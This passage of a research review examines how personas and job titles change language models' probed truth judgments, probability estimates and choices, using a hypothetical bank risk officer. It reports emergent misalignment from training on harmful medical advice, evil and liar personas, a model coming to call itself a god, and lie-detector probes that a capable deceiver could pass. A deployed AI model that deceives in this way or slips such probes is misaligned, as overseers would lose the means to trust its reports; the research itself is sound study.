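The most direct study of roles is *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). It uses 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 falsehoods the person would probably have believed, such as Darwin's belief that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false today, a probe that detects only truth should give similar results for each, and any difference under the persona must be related to what the persona believed.

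Sturgeon and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B these personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, placed in the conversation, hinted at the character without naming it.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training started from a short written constitution for the character. Another model wrote answers that followed it, the trained model learned to prefer those to its own out-of-character answers, and it then trained on self-descriptions in character.

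For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment, the effect seen when models trained to write insecure code then expressed ill will toward people. They trained the Llama model on harmful medical advice instead, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 6% of open-ended questions, up from none.

The model clearly adopted most of the personas. When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, it answered in character every time under the system prompt, 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only about half the time after 32 biographical facts.

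To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1:

c = (s − average false score) / (average true score − average false score)

After persona fine-tuning, the average score for false statements that the personas would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both in the personas' time and now scored 0.86. The model could talk fluently about the aether as Darwin, but its activations still placed the aether closer to the false statements than to the true ones.

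Two behavioural tests supported the same conclusion. In one, the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
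| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The order of the shifts is more trustworthy than their ratios. The 0.28 comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them. The 0.124 also seems to be a slightly different quantity. Elsewhere the paper gives the same number as the difference between the two kinds of falsehood, at an earlier layer than the one used for emergent misalignment. At the later layer, that difference is 0.201.

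Training on bad medical advice changed the model's judgments about history more than a procedure designed to instil the character of Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that the model already contains Darwin as a role and only has to select it, whereas emergent misalignment alters how the model connects harm, authority and truth. Scores for neutral facts hardly moved, so even the training on bad medical advice did not make the model lose track of facts in general.

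Giving a model a job title at a bank is most like using the system prompt, the lightest of these interventions. If telling a model "you are Darwin" barely shifts its internal judgment toward treating the aether as real, telling it "you are a risk officer" probably doesn't change what it knows about lending.

### The trace a role leaves

Role-play does leave some trace, though. Sturgeon and colleagues call it the protection gap:

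gap = (change in score for falsehoods the persona believed) − (change for falsehoods the persona rejected)

Under the system prompt, at layer 30 of Llama's 80, scores fell by an average of 0.91 for the persona's own falsehoods and 1.88 for those it rejects, a gap of 0.97. The general fall is weak evidence about belief, because scores for plainly true statements also fell, by 2.38, and chat formatting alone can shift all the scores. It is more informative that scores for the persona's beliefs fell less than scores for other falsehoods on similar topics.

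At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.56 for Open Character Training and 0.46 for the biographical facts. The gap was positive for all 15 personas under the first two methods. These are raw probe scores, so they can't be compared with the shifts in the table. On a rescaled measure, the gap for persona fine-tuning was only about 0.08 at layer 30.

Part of the trace may have little to do with the particular persona. At layer 30 of Llama, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, 32 facts from the other personas' lives produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about 0.35. Much of the effect of the biographical facts on Llama therefore seems to come from reading about any historical life. On the smaller model Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

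### Readings that flip

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind report results that look quite different in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a factuality probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B, then replayed conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one it discussed its own consciousness, and in another it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. After these conversations, the probe scored false answers on the topic as more factual than true ones. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking.

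Readings for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same, so the result is overstated when other writers cite it, as they sometimes do, as showing that a model's sense of fact depends on its persona. The model's answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, it still got 95% of the general science questions right, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had taken a position. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs in any deeper sense.

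This is less reassuring for the bank than the Darwin result. The risk officer's conversation is about the borrower's default, so the default is more like the chakra example than the vacuum one.

Preferences vary with the persona as well. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, inferred how much each model valued each task, and trained a probe to predict those values from activations. A probe trained only on the default Assistant scored harmless replies above harmful ones. When Gemma 3 27B was given an evil persona, the same probe scored the harmful replies higher.

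The Assistant's probe had evidently picked up something that the personas share. The evil persona's preferences were mildly opposed to the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15, yet the probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That is a weak prediction, but a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would have produced a negative correlation. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from the other's could also swing the choices of every persona tested, from about 5% to about 95% on average. The personas seem to partly share an internal scale of good and bad, but rate things differently on it.

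Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference underlying all the personas and found no clear sign of one, which fits the persona-based views that Beckmann and Butlin describe. Sharing between personas also has limits. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the Assistant was practically useless on a version of the model fine-tuned to be a sadist.

Their preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, and on Gemma this separation reversed when a prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar. The reversal is weak evidence that the model's judgment of the facts had changed, because a probe built on a separate text-reading model also reversed under an instruction to lie. The wording of the prompt alone may therefore produce the effect. Also, a model playing a liar who prefers falsehoods would still have to distinguish false statements from true ones.

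### Does the method explain the disagreement?

The two studies looked at different parts of the conversation, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain why their results disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took their reading at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own answer. A reading from the answer might reflect the role more, because the answer has to suit the role, while a user's claim is something to assess. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's turn made no significant difference to their results.

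A bigger concern is that the probes may not measure truth. In ordinary training data, the true answer is usually also the more likely one and the one that follows instructions. A probe that has learned to detect likelihood or instruction-following can therefore look like a truth probe until a role makes these properties conflict. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on cases designed to create such conflicts. In one test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

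They also wrote prompts for 15 personas who deny established facts, among them a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They placed the true answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight probes could not reliably distinguish the two answers, but a new probe could. Its training data included simple facts whose correct answers conflicted with an instruction, so it could not succeed by tracking whether an answer followed the instruction. The study's three models included Llama 3.3 70B, which Sturgeon and colleagues used, and Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues used. Both models evidently still carried information about what is true while answering as someone who denies it.

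A probe's readings can be almost completely reversed even when the model's activations still contain the correct information. In Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model learned a game in which it told a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and gave a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained one probe only on conversations with the ally, where the true number and the expected answer are always the same. On conversations with the rival, its AUC was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. However, the prompt stated the secret number, so the second probe may only have detected a copy of what the model had just read.

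This probably explains much of what Lampinen and colleagues saw, but it may not explain all of it. They anticipated the simplest version of the problem and trained their probe partly on conversations in which the user declares an "opposite day" and wants every answer reversed. That keeps the probe from simply tracking the instructed answer in that one setting, but it could still track whatever answer fits a long conversation. A good test would be to run the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues on the consciousness and chakra conversations. So far, that probe has been tested only on one-line persona prompts, which are much shorter.

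Jayabahu found a second problem relevant to the Darwin study. Training a fresh probe for each condition can create differences that a single fixed probe doesn't show. For one prompt, a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.080 and a fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on conversations with the ally. Sturgeon and colleagues trained fresh probes for their fine-tuned models. When they used the original probe instead, the shift under emergent misalignment was as large or larger, and character training still raised the scores of the persona's own falsehoods. The apparent drop in the scores of modern truths did not hold up with the original probe, although the model denied such truths far more often in conversation.

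### Does the model act on its judgment?

Even a judgment that stays the same in every role is of limited use to the bank if the model doesn't act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid, pick up a key and open a door. Before the model had done any reasoning, probes on its activations could identify whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with no errors on positions they hadn't been trained on. But the moves it made at that point were often poor, judged by the value it seemed to attach to each position. The average move was worth 0.467 less than the best move given what the probes read, and 0.268 less when the model reasoned first. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

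The estimated size of that loss may be inaccurate because the researchers had to infer the model's values from its moves. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing randomly among the four directions would get 25% right.

A model's stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with its choices. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then showed the models a market price for each event and let them bet. A model that puts an event at 60% should bet on it when the market price is 50%. No model bet on the side its own estimate favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates more often than not. Deference to the market could explain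 small bets, but not bets in the opposite direction. The models chose the same side 85–90% of the time when the researchers changed the payoff rule, so they were not betting at random.

Those models are old by now, and the gap looks smaller in stronger ones. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that works without knowing what a model wants. They asked for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. Suppose the model gives 0.30 for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses only some of them. If the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model had information that its 0.30 left out. A stated probability p that contained everything the model knew would make the diagnosis a useless clue to the patient's true state θ:

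P(θ given p and the diagnosis) = P(θ given p)

All four models failed this test on all four medical tasks. But knowing the model's decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's state by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing would not prove sincerity, because a sufficiently capable deceiver could also pass.

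The best models that Smolin and Wilder tested came closer still, with a single number accounting for most of their answers and decisions. But another of their experiments suggests that a model in a role does more than report a judgment it already has. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times without naming a probability, then asked for one repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which stretch of reasoning the answer followed. The model seems to form part of its estimate as it reasons, so two sessions with the same role and the same file can reach different estimates. The bank would have to run each role many times before it could attribute the gap between 0.30 and 0.45 to the role.

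### True, false or 30% likely

The bank could not use any of the truth probes to determine whether its model's internal estimate of the probability of default is 0.30 or 0.45. The probes are trained on statements already known to be true or false, and whether this borrower will default within a year is not yet known.

It is tempting to overlook this because most probes do produce a number between 0 and 1, using the formula

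q = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

But q measures how confidently the classifier labels a statement true. Doubling both w and b leaves every label unchanged but raises a q of 0.70 to 0.84. When a probe separates its training statements perfectly, those statements don't determine the scale of w and b, so q depends on how strongly the researcher penalises large weights. Similarly, the Darwin study's rescaled score of 0.43 for Victorian falsehoods doesn't mean that the model assigns a 43% probability to the aether existing.

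*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by using a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The paper calibrates the probe's outputs on a separate set of statements and treats the probability of "true" as the model's degree of support. This gives the number a more consistent meaning, but it is still the probability that a statement belongs in a category. A model could be quite certain that a borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting, and it isn't obvious which category "the borrower will default" should then fall into.

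To train a probe for its question, the bank would need examples with known probabilities, such as borrowers from groups whose default rates it knows. It could show the model these borrowers under several roles and train the probe to predict the default rate from the model's activations. Mixing the roles would make it harder for the probe to learn what a forecaster in particular tends to answer. The bank could then read the probe while the model answered as a risk officer, a role left out of the training. If, over many runs, the probe gave 0.30 for a borrower while the risk officer answered 0.45, the most likely explanation would be that the role had changed the model's answer but not its internal estimate.

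## How much do estimates and choices differ between roles?

The bank's 0.30 and 0.45 are invented figures. Most measurements so far suggest that a job title alone changes a model's estimates by much less than the gap between them. But this evidence is indirect, because most studies compare roles with human experts, or compare how often each role is right, instead of comparing one role's answers with another's.

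### Forecasts

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters between 2013 and 2025. In each round, it answered as 2,368 different personas with expertise in economics, taken from a public collection of about 370 million character descriptions. For each persona, the model received the central bank's latest press release and a summary of the economy, then forecast inflation, growth and unemployment. For comparison, it also answered 100 times per round without a persona.

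The personas changed the average forecast error by 0.01 percentage points, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). They also hardly disagreed with each other. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation among personas was 0.030 percentage points in a typical round, compared with 0.164 among the human forecasters. The model gave its forecasts to one decimal place, so a spread of 0.030 would result if nine personas in ten gave the same figure and the tenth gave one 0.1 higher. For long-run unemployment, the spread was 0.024 among personas and 0.582 among humans.

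Some of the spread among personas is random, because the model ran at a temperature of 1. Iadisernia and Camassa could have estimated how much by measuring the spread among the 100 answers given without a persona, but they compared the personas only with the human panel. The 0.030 is therefore an upper limit on the personas' effect, which could be close to zero.

The set-up also made disagreement unlikely. The study kept only personas that were neutral, focused on Europe and knowledgeable about monetary policy, which excluded, for example, a technologist who thinks central banks hold back growth. The prompt included the medians of past surveys, which gave every persona the same starting point. Because the model gave single figures instead of probabilities, the study doesn't show whether some personas were more uncertain than others.

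Two earlier studies that Iadisernia and Camassa cite did find differences. Hansen and colleagues based their personas on the real participants in the American version of the survey, and accuracy fell when they replaced these personas with a generic forecaster. Zarifhonarvar gave personas political leanings and found partisan bias in their inflation forecasts, similar to that in human surveys. A political leaning often comes with an opinion about the economy, while being an economist doesn't imply any particular forecast.

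Superforecaster personas barely changed accuracy in the tests by Schoenegger and colleagues. This was true of both the short persona described earlier and a longer one tested on six models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Changing the forecasting method in the prompt had more effect. The average forecast was 38.4% when the prompt combined base rates with a question about 100 similar cases, and 50% when it took the model through a series of odds ratios. In the first set of tests, each model answered each question only once per prompt, so it is unclear how much of the persona's effect on individual forecasts would also have appeared with a trivial change of wording.

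*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) found that job titles did affect the accuracy of labour market forecasts. Models answering as an HR manager or an industry researcher were more accurate than models answering as a policy researcher, which tended to overstate the uncertainty. According to the paper, models in the two practical roles concentrated on hiring trends and business cycles. If that is right, the job title affected accuracy partly by leading the model to rely on different evidence.

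### Panels of roles

Some systems assign roles because they want disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make independent estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and then revise. They replaced the experts with one model playing five personas. The estimate of panellist j in round r is

q_j^(r) = M(Q, E, π_j, F^(r−1))

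M is the model, Q the quantity to estimate, E the evidence, π_j the persona and F^(r−1) the summary of the previous round. Within a round, the panellists differ only in persona.

In one test, the panel estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The panel's average was off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, depending on the benchmark. But an average of five roles can be accurate because the roles agree or because their errors cancel out, so these figures don't show how far apart the roles' estimates were. The first round of such a panel would be a good place to measure this, because the panellists have the same evidence and haven't yet read each other's reasons.

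Roles that run on one model also tend to share mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small model played every part in a hearing on a factual claim, including an advocate, a challenger and a supposedly independent auditor. The auditor overturned no verdicts, but this was weak evidence that the verdicts were right because the roles did not make independent errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improved forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups that ran on a single model. Agreement between the bank's risk officer and its forecaster would therefore be weak evidence that their number was right.

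### Likelihood judgments

People vary widely in their answers about how likely something is. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested whether personas would make a model's answers vary as much. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each of 210 short inferences from 0 to 100, such as "There was an accident on the highway" followed by "Traffic was worse than usual". Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each inference 30 times. The models' answers almost never varied as much as people's.

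Kamath and colleagues then repeated the test on 30 of the inferences, with a different persona for each of the 30 answers. Each persona described a demographic group or a psychological type. The models' answers still varied less than people's. Raising the temperature didn't close the gap either, and some models began producing endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's.

However, human variation is a demanding standard. People differ in their experience of highways and in how they use a scale, and a persona changes neither of those for the model. A shift from 0.30 to 0.45 would be expensive for the bank but could look small next to the disagreement among 28 people. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, where people disagreed most, which may explain some of the missing variation. Each persona rated each inference only once, so the results mix any effect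 of the persona with the randomness of a single reply.

### Choices

A role could change what a model chooses even if its estimates stayed the same. Economists use a revealed-preference test to check whether choices are consistent with each other. Suppose a buyer has 100 points to spend on two goods, A and B, and the prices change between rounds.

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Purchase | Cost of the other round's purchase |
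|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 A and 40 B | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 A and 20 B | 80 |

In each round, the buyer could have bought what they chose in the other round and had 20 points left over. If the buyer always wants more of at least one good, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that only appear across a chain of several rounds.

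The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious the contradictions are, with a score of 1 for a fully consistent buyer. To calculate it, the tester shrinks every budget by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. Here the factor is 0.80, because 80 points would be just enough to buy the alternative.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave this kind of test to a generic agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist, with 100 runs of 25 rounds each. This is the experiment Andrews cites on specialist roles. All three agents were the same OpenAI model, o1-mini, with different system prompts, although the paper sometimes describes the specialists as trained for their fields.

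| Agent | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 99 | 0.916 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
| Generic, labelled "new" | 70 | 0.850 |

The number of violations hardly distinguishes the roles, since the generic agent had more than the biotechnology expert, but the specialists' contradictions were much more serious. The paper doesn't explain the "new" generic agent, but that agent's results suggest that scores can also change, though much less, for reasons other than a change of role.

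The specialists' scores are suspiciously low. A buyer who spent the whole budget on the more expensive good whenever it cost eight times as much as the other would score about 0.125, and the biotechnology expert averaged about the same. A misunderstanding of the task or an error in processing the answers seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in the model's preferences.

The experiment also tested consistency only within each role. To compare two roles, a tester could pool their purchases. If the forecaster made the first purchase in the example and the risk officer made the second, each would pass alone, but their pooled purchases would score 0.80. This would show that the two roles have different preferences, which may be what the bank wants, but not that they disagree about any probability.

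### Accuracy and behaviour

Much of the research on roles measures how well a model does on exams. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each of 12 prompts. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved on the baseline for any model. On the other 300 questions, expert personas improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by up to about nine percentage points but produced no significant gains for the other five models.

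Personas with little knowledge, such as a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer about 42% of the time when its persona was an expert in an unrelated field. The baseline was not entirely free of a role, since its system prompt described the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

Two roles can get similar exam scores and still give different answers. Two roles that each get 70 out of 100 questions right could disagree on as many as 60 if they never miss the same question. Basil and colleagues found large effects on individual questions, in both directions. These effects matter to a bank that decides on one borrower at a time.

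Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked when a persona ought to make a difference, and proposed three criteria:

- Expertise advantage: an expert persona should do at least as well in its own field as the model does without a persona.
- Robustness: irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should have no effect.
- Fidelity: relevant attributes should have the expected effect, so a persona with a college education should do better than one with only primary school.

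One study tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert personas did no significant harm in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But irrelevant details in a persona had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of the tasks, and the largest drop in accuracy was almost 30 percentage points. Relevant attributes had small effects on average. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with each additional level of education and by 0.8 with each additional level of specialization.

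The robustness measure uses the worst result among 12 names or six colours, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical detail. If each name changed the score at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the worst of the 12 would be about 1.6 points below the baseline on average. But random variation of that size can't explain a drop of almost 30 points.

If the bank has declared that its forecaster and risk officer are estimating the same thing, their job titles should not affect their estimates of the probability of default. But if an irrelevant detail such as a favourite colour can change a model's exam results, a job title could also change its probability estimates without good reason.

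A job title can also lead a model to express traits that the prompt doesn't mention. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave models personas defined by occupation, mood, personality or politics. A persona of one kind often led the model to express stable traits of another kind, partly because of stereotypes and partly because of the model's own defaults. A model told only that it is a risk officer could therefore sound gloomy.

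The setting may matter more than the persona. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. In each game, the player could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played the games in 1,890 sessions under ten personas, such as a methodical learner and one who prefers conversation.

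The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The models talked most during the outbreak, read most when investigating the computer fault and ran the most tests after the theft. In two of the three models, however, talking more during the outbreak was associated with less success.

The ratio depends on the choice of stories and personas, and more extreme personas would probably have reduced it. Within a single story, the outbreak game, one model's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on its persona. A persona was more likely to have the same effect in every game if its description named a concrete action. One persona preferred "conversation" and "discussion". When Wang and colleagues rewrote its description in abstract terms, the average correlation between its behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

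Wang and colleagues used learning styles and left out roles such as "you are a cautious analyst" because they expected those to carry over too easily between games. They also measured actions rather than estimates. If the pattern holds for estimates, telling a model "you are a risk officer" might change its estimates little by itself, while telling it to "treat missing documents as a warning sign" or giving it a story about a bank in trouble would change them more.

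### A direct test

No published experiment appears to directly measure whether a model's probabilities for the same events, given the same evidence, differ more between roles than within one role. Any such experiment needs a noise floor, which is how much answers vary when the role stays the same.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, assessed what remedy each complaint deserved after other models had rewritten the complaints in the voices of different personas. The table shows the average distance between two of Jev's assessments of the same complaint, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes.

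| What changed | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| Order of the options | 0.058 |
| Wording, with the same persona | 0.091 |
| Wording and persona | 0.092 |

The first and last rows differ by about 0.07, but almost all of that came from the rewording rather than the personas. The personas belonged to the writers of the complaints, so the study doesn't measure the effect of giving Jev a role. But a role instruction also changes the wording of a prompt, so researchers studying roles could also mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the role.

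A direct test could use the 14 events that Andrews and Sarkar built from a stock's next-day return. The prompt contains all the evidence, so every role has the same information. The tester could follow *Probability Contracts* (2026) and specify in advance the event, the evidence, how to read a probability from the reply, and which relations should hold between answers. Every prompt should also ask for a best estimate, so that the model doesn't give a planning figure when it answers as the risk officer.

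The tester would need at least five versions of the role instruction: no role, a forecaster, a risk officer, the forecaster instruction reworded, and a forecaster whose favourite colour is green. The last two should give the same answers as the plain forecaster, so any difference is part of the noise floor.

Each role should answer every question several times, so that variation in one role's answers can be distinguished from disagreement between roles. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) ran each of 31 personas ten times per item on a different task, comparing stories. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) averaged three replies per prompt before measuring how far a forecast moved when a particular news article was left out, and compared that change with the ordinary variation between replies to the same prompt.

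The tester needs several wordings of each question as well as repeated runs of the same prompt. In a preliminary test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the same number in all 30 runs of the same prompt, but it might have given another number if the wording had changed.

Suppose the answers within each role have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the tester averages n independent answers per role. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of

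√(2 × 0.05² / n)

With one answer per role, the standard error of the gap between two roles is 0.071, and a gap of 0.15 or more would appear by chance about once in 30 comparisons. With 15 answers per role, the standard error is 0.018, and a gap that large would almost never appear by chance.

The tester can also calculate an arbitrage profit across roles, by letting the bettor trade with both. Let p_i^A and p_i^B be the probabilities that roles A and B give to event E_i, and let π(E_i) be its probability under a distribution π. The profit is

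L(A, B) = min_π max_i max(|π(E_i) − p_i^A|, |π(E_i) − p_i^B|)

If each role is coherent by itself, L(A, B) is exactly half the largest gap between the roles on any event, as it was for the bank. L(A, B) can't be smaller, because any single probability is at least half the gap away from one of the two answers. The average of the two roles' distributions attains this minimum, since it lies halfway between their answers for every event. If a role is incoherent, L(A, B) also includes the effects of its incoherence.

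Even two runs of the same role can produce a profit when the tester pools them. The tester should therefore run each role twice and subtract the profit within roles from the profit across them:

role effect = average of L(A_j, B_k) over all four pairs of runs − average of L(A_1, A_2) and L(B_1, B_2)

For example, suppose the model estimates the probability of default as 0.30 and 0.32 in two runs as the forecaster, and as 0.45 and 0.43 in two runs as the risk officer. All four runs are coherent. The average profit is 0.065 between runs in different roles and 0.01 between runs in the same role, so the role effect is the difference, 0.055.

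With five instructions, 14 events, 100 stock-date pairs, three wordings and five runs, the test would take 105,000 queries. That is fewer than the 118,400 sets of forecasts that Iadisernia and Camassa collected from their personas. The test should use current models, because most existing studies tested models from 2024 or 2025.

Questions about stock returns may understate the effect of roles, because the prompt includes past frequencies that a model could base its answer on in any role. The tester should therefore add a second set of questions based on written evidence, such as borrowers' files. This kind of evidence leaves more room for a risk officer and a forecaster to read the same file differently, and Potash found that models were less coherent with verbal evidence even when their role did not change.

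## What can go wrong in deployed systems when roles disagree?

Company reports are written evidence that leaves room for interpretation. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve open-weight models would read the same report differently when assigned different investor roles. They used 3,575 annual and quarterly filings from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

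### A neutral score that moved with the role

For each filing, the model gave two scores between −1 (very bad news for the share) and +1 (very good news). The personalised score could be tailored to the investor. The evidence score had to reflect what a neutral analyst would conclude from the text, and the system prompt stated that it must not depend on the user. So the risk officer's excuse, that its 0.45 is only a planning figure, doesn't apply to the evidence score.

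Asaad and colleagues compared three conditions:

- Own passages: the model took one of nine investor roles, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. The role also shaped the search that picked eight passages from the filing, so different roles could read different text.
- Shared passages: the model kept its role, but a neutral search picked the eight passages once and every role read exactly the same text.
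- User profile: the model read the shared passages as a neutral analyst, and a note described the investor's mindset as the user's.

Comparing the effect of a role with its own passages and with shared passages separates two explanations. If roles disagree because they find different evidence, giving them the same text should remove the disagreement. If they interpret evidence differently, it should remain. The share that remains is

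retained share = |effect with shared passages| / |effect with own passages|

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored filings 0.23 lower on average as a short seller than as a neutral analyst when each role picked its own passages, and 0.20 lower when both roles read the same passages. Across all twelve models and the four roles in the main comparison, an average of 69% of the effect remained when the roles shared passages, with a range of 44% to 89% between models, so most of the disagreement came from how the roles interpreted the passages.

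The search can matter more for a single filing. The short seller and the "long-only" investor, who looks for strong companies to hold, disagreed most about a 2023 quarterly report from Coca-Cola. The company had $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a tax dispute worth about $5.6 billion. When each role searched for its own passages, their evidence scores were 1.20 apart. When both read the same passages, the long-only investor gave +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling. The remaining gap of 0.50 was only 42% of the original, although Asaad and colleagues attribute the larger part of this disagreement to interpretation.

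The risk manager is the role most like the bank's risk officer. On the same passages, nine of the twelve models scored filings between 0.15 and 0.57 lower as a risk manager than as a neutral analyst, while two small Gemma models scored them higher. The prompt also told the risk manager to look for hazards and focus on tail risks, which are unlikely but severe losses. This is probably why the role's effects look much larger than those of job titles on economic forecasts. By contrast, the role of an ordinary retail investor who reads carefully changed the score by 0.06 or less in eleven of the models. The scores are not probabilities, so a drop of 0.27 can't be converted into a change in the chance of default.

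The results also don't show that the neutral analyst was right. The scores did contain some information. Averaged over roles and models, shares in the top fifth by evidence score beat those in the bottom fifth by about 3 percentage points over the following year. The ranking predicted returns in nearly every role, so changing the role seems mainly to have moved all the scores up or down together. If so, an investor who compares companies scored in the same role is fairly safe, but one who sells every share below a fixed score could sell or keep the same share depending on the role.

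### Two partial remedies

Presenting the mindset as the user's, instead of assigning it to the model as a role, helped considerably. Replacing the short seller role with a profile of a user worried about large losses reduced the effect on the evidence score by 51% to 87%, depending on the model, with a median of 73%. Across all role and profile pairs with a sizeable initial effect, the median reduction was 61%, though the effect grew in 5 of 37 cases.

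Part of the improvement may come from the user profile's milder wording. The short seller's prompt encouraged scepticism about management and a search for hidden liabilities, while the profile mentioned only attention to debt and bad news. Moving the viewpoint into a user profile also helped less outside finance. On summaries of medical trials, roles such as a clinician or an insurer changed DeepSeek's evidence score by 0.114, close to the median of 0.14 in finance, but the move reduced this change by only 11%. In government reports and court opinions, the roles had little effect to begin with.

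The other remedy was to report the neutral and personalised scores separately. Asaad and colleagues measured how well this worked by the leakage:

leakage = |change in evidence score| / (|change in evidence score| + |change in personalised score|)

If a user's profile lowers the evidence score by 0.05 and the personalised score by 0.20, the leakage is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. Perfect separation would give 0, and equal changes in both scores would give 0.5. Average leakage ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B, and larger models were not reliably better.

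Low leakage doesn't show how much the separate scores helped, because the models reported both scores in all three conditions. Leakage can also be low just because the personalised score changed a lot. A bank that shows its staff a "neutral" score should therefore check directly that this score stays the same when the user's profile changes.

### Less noise, more bias

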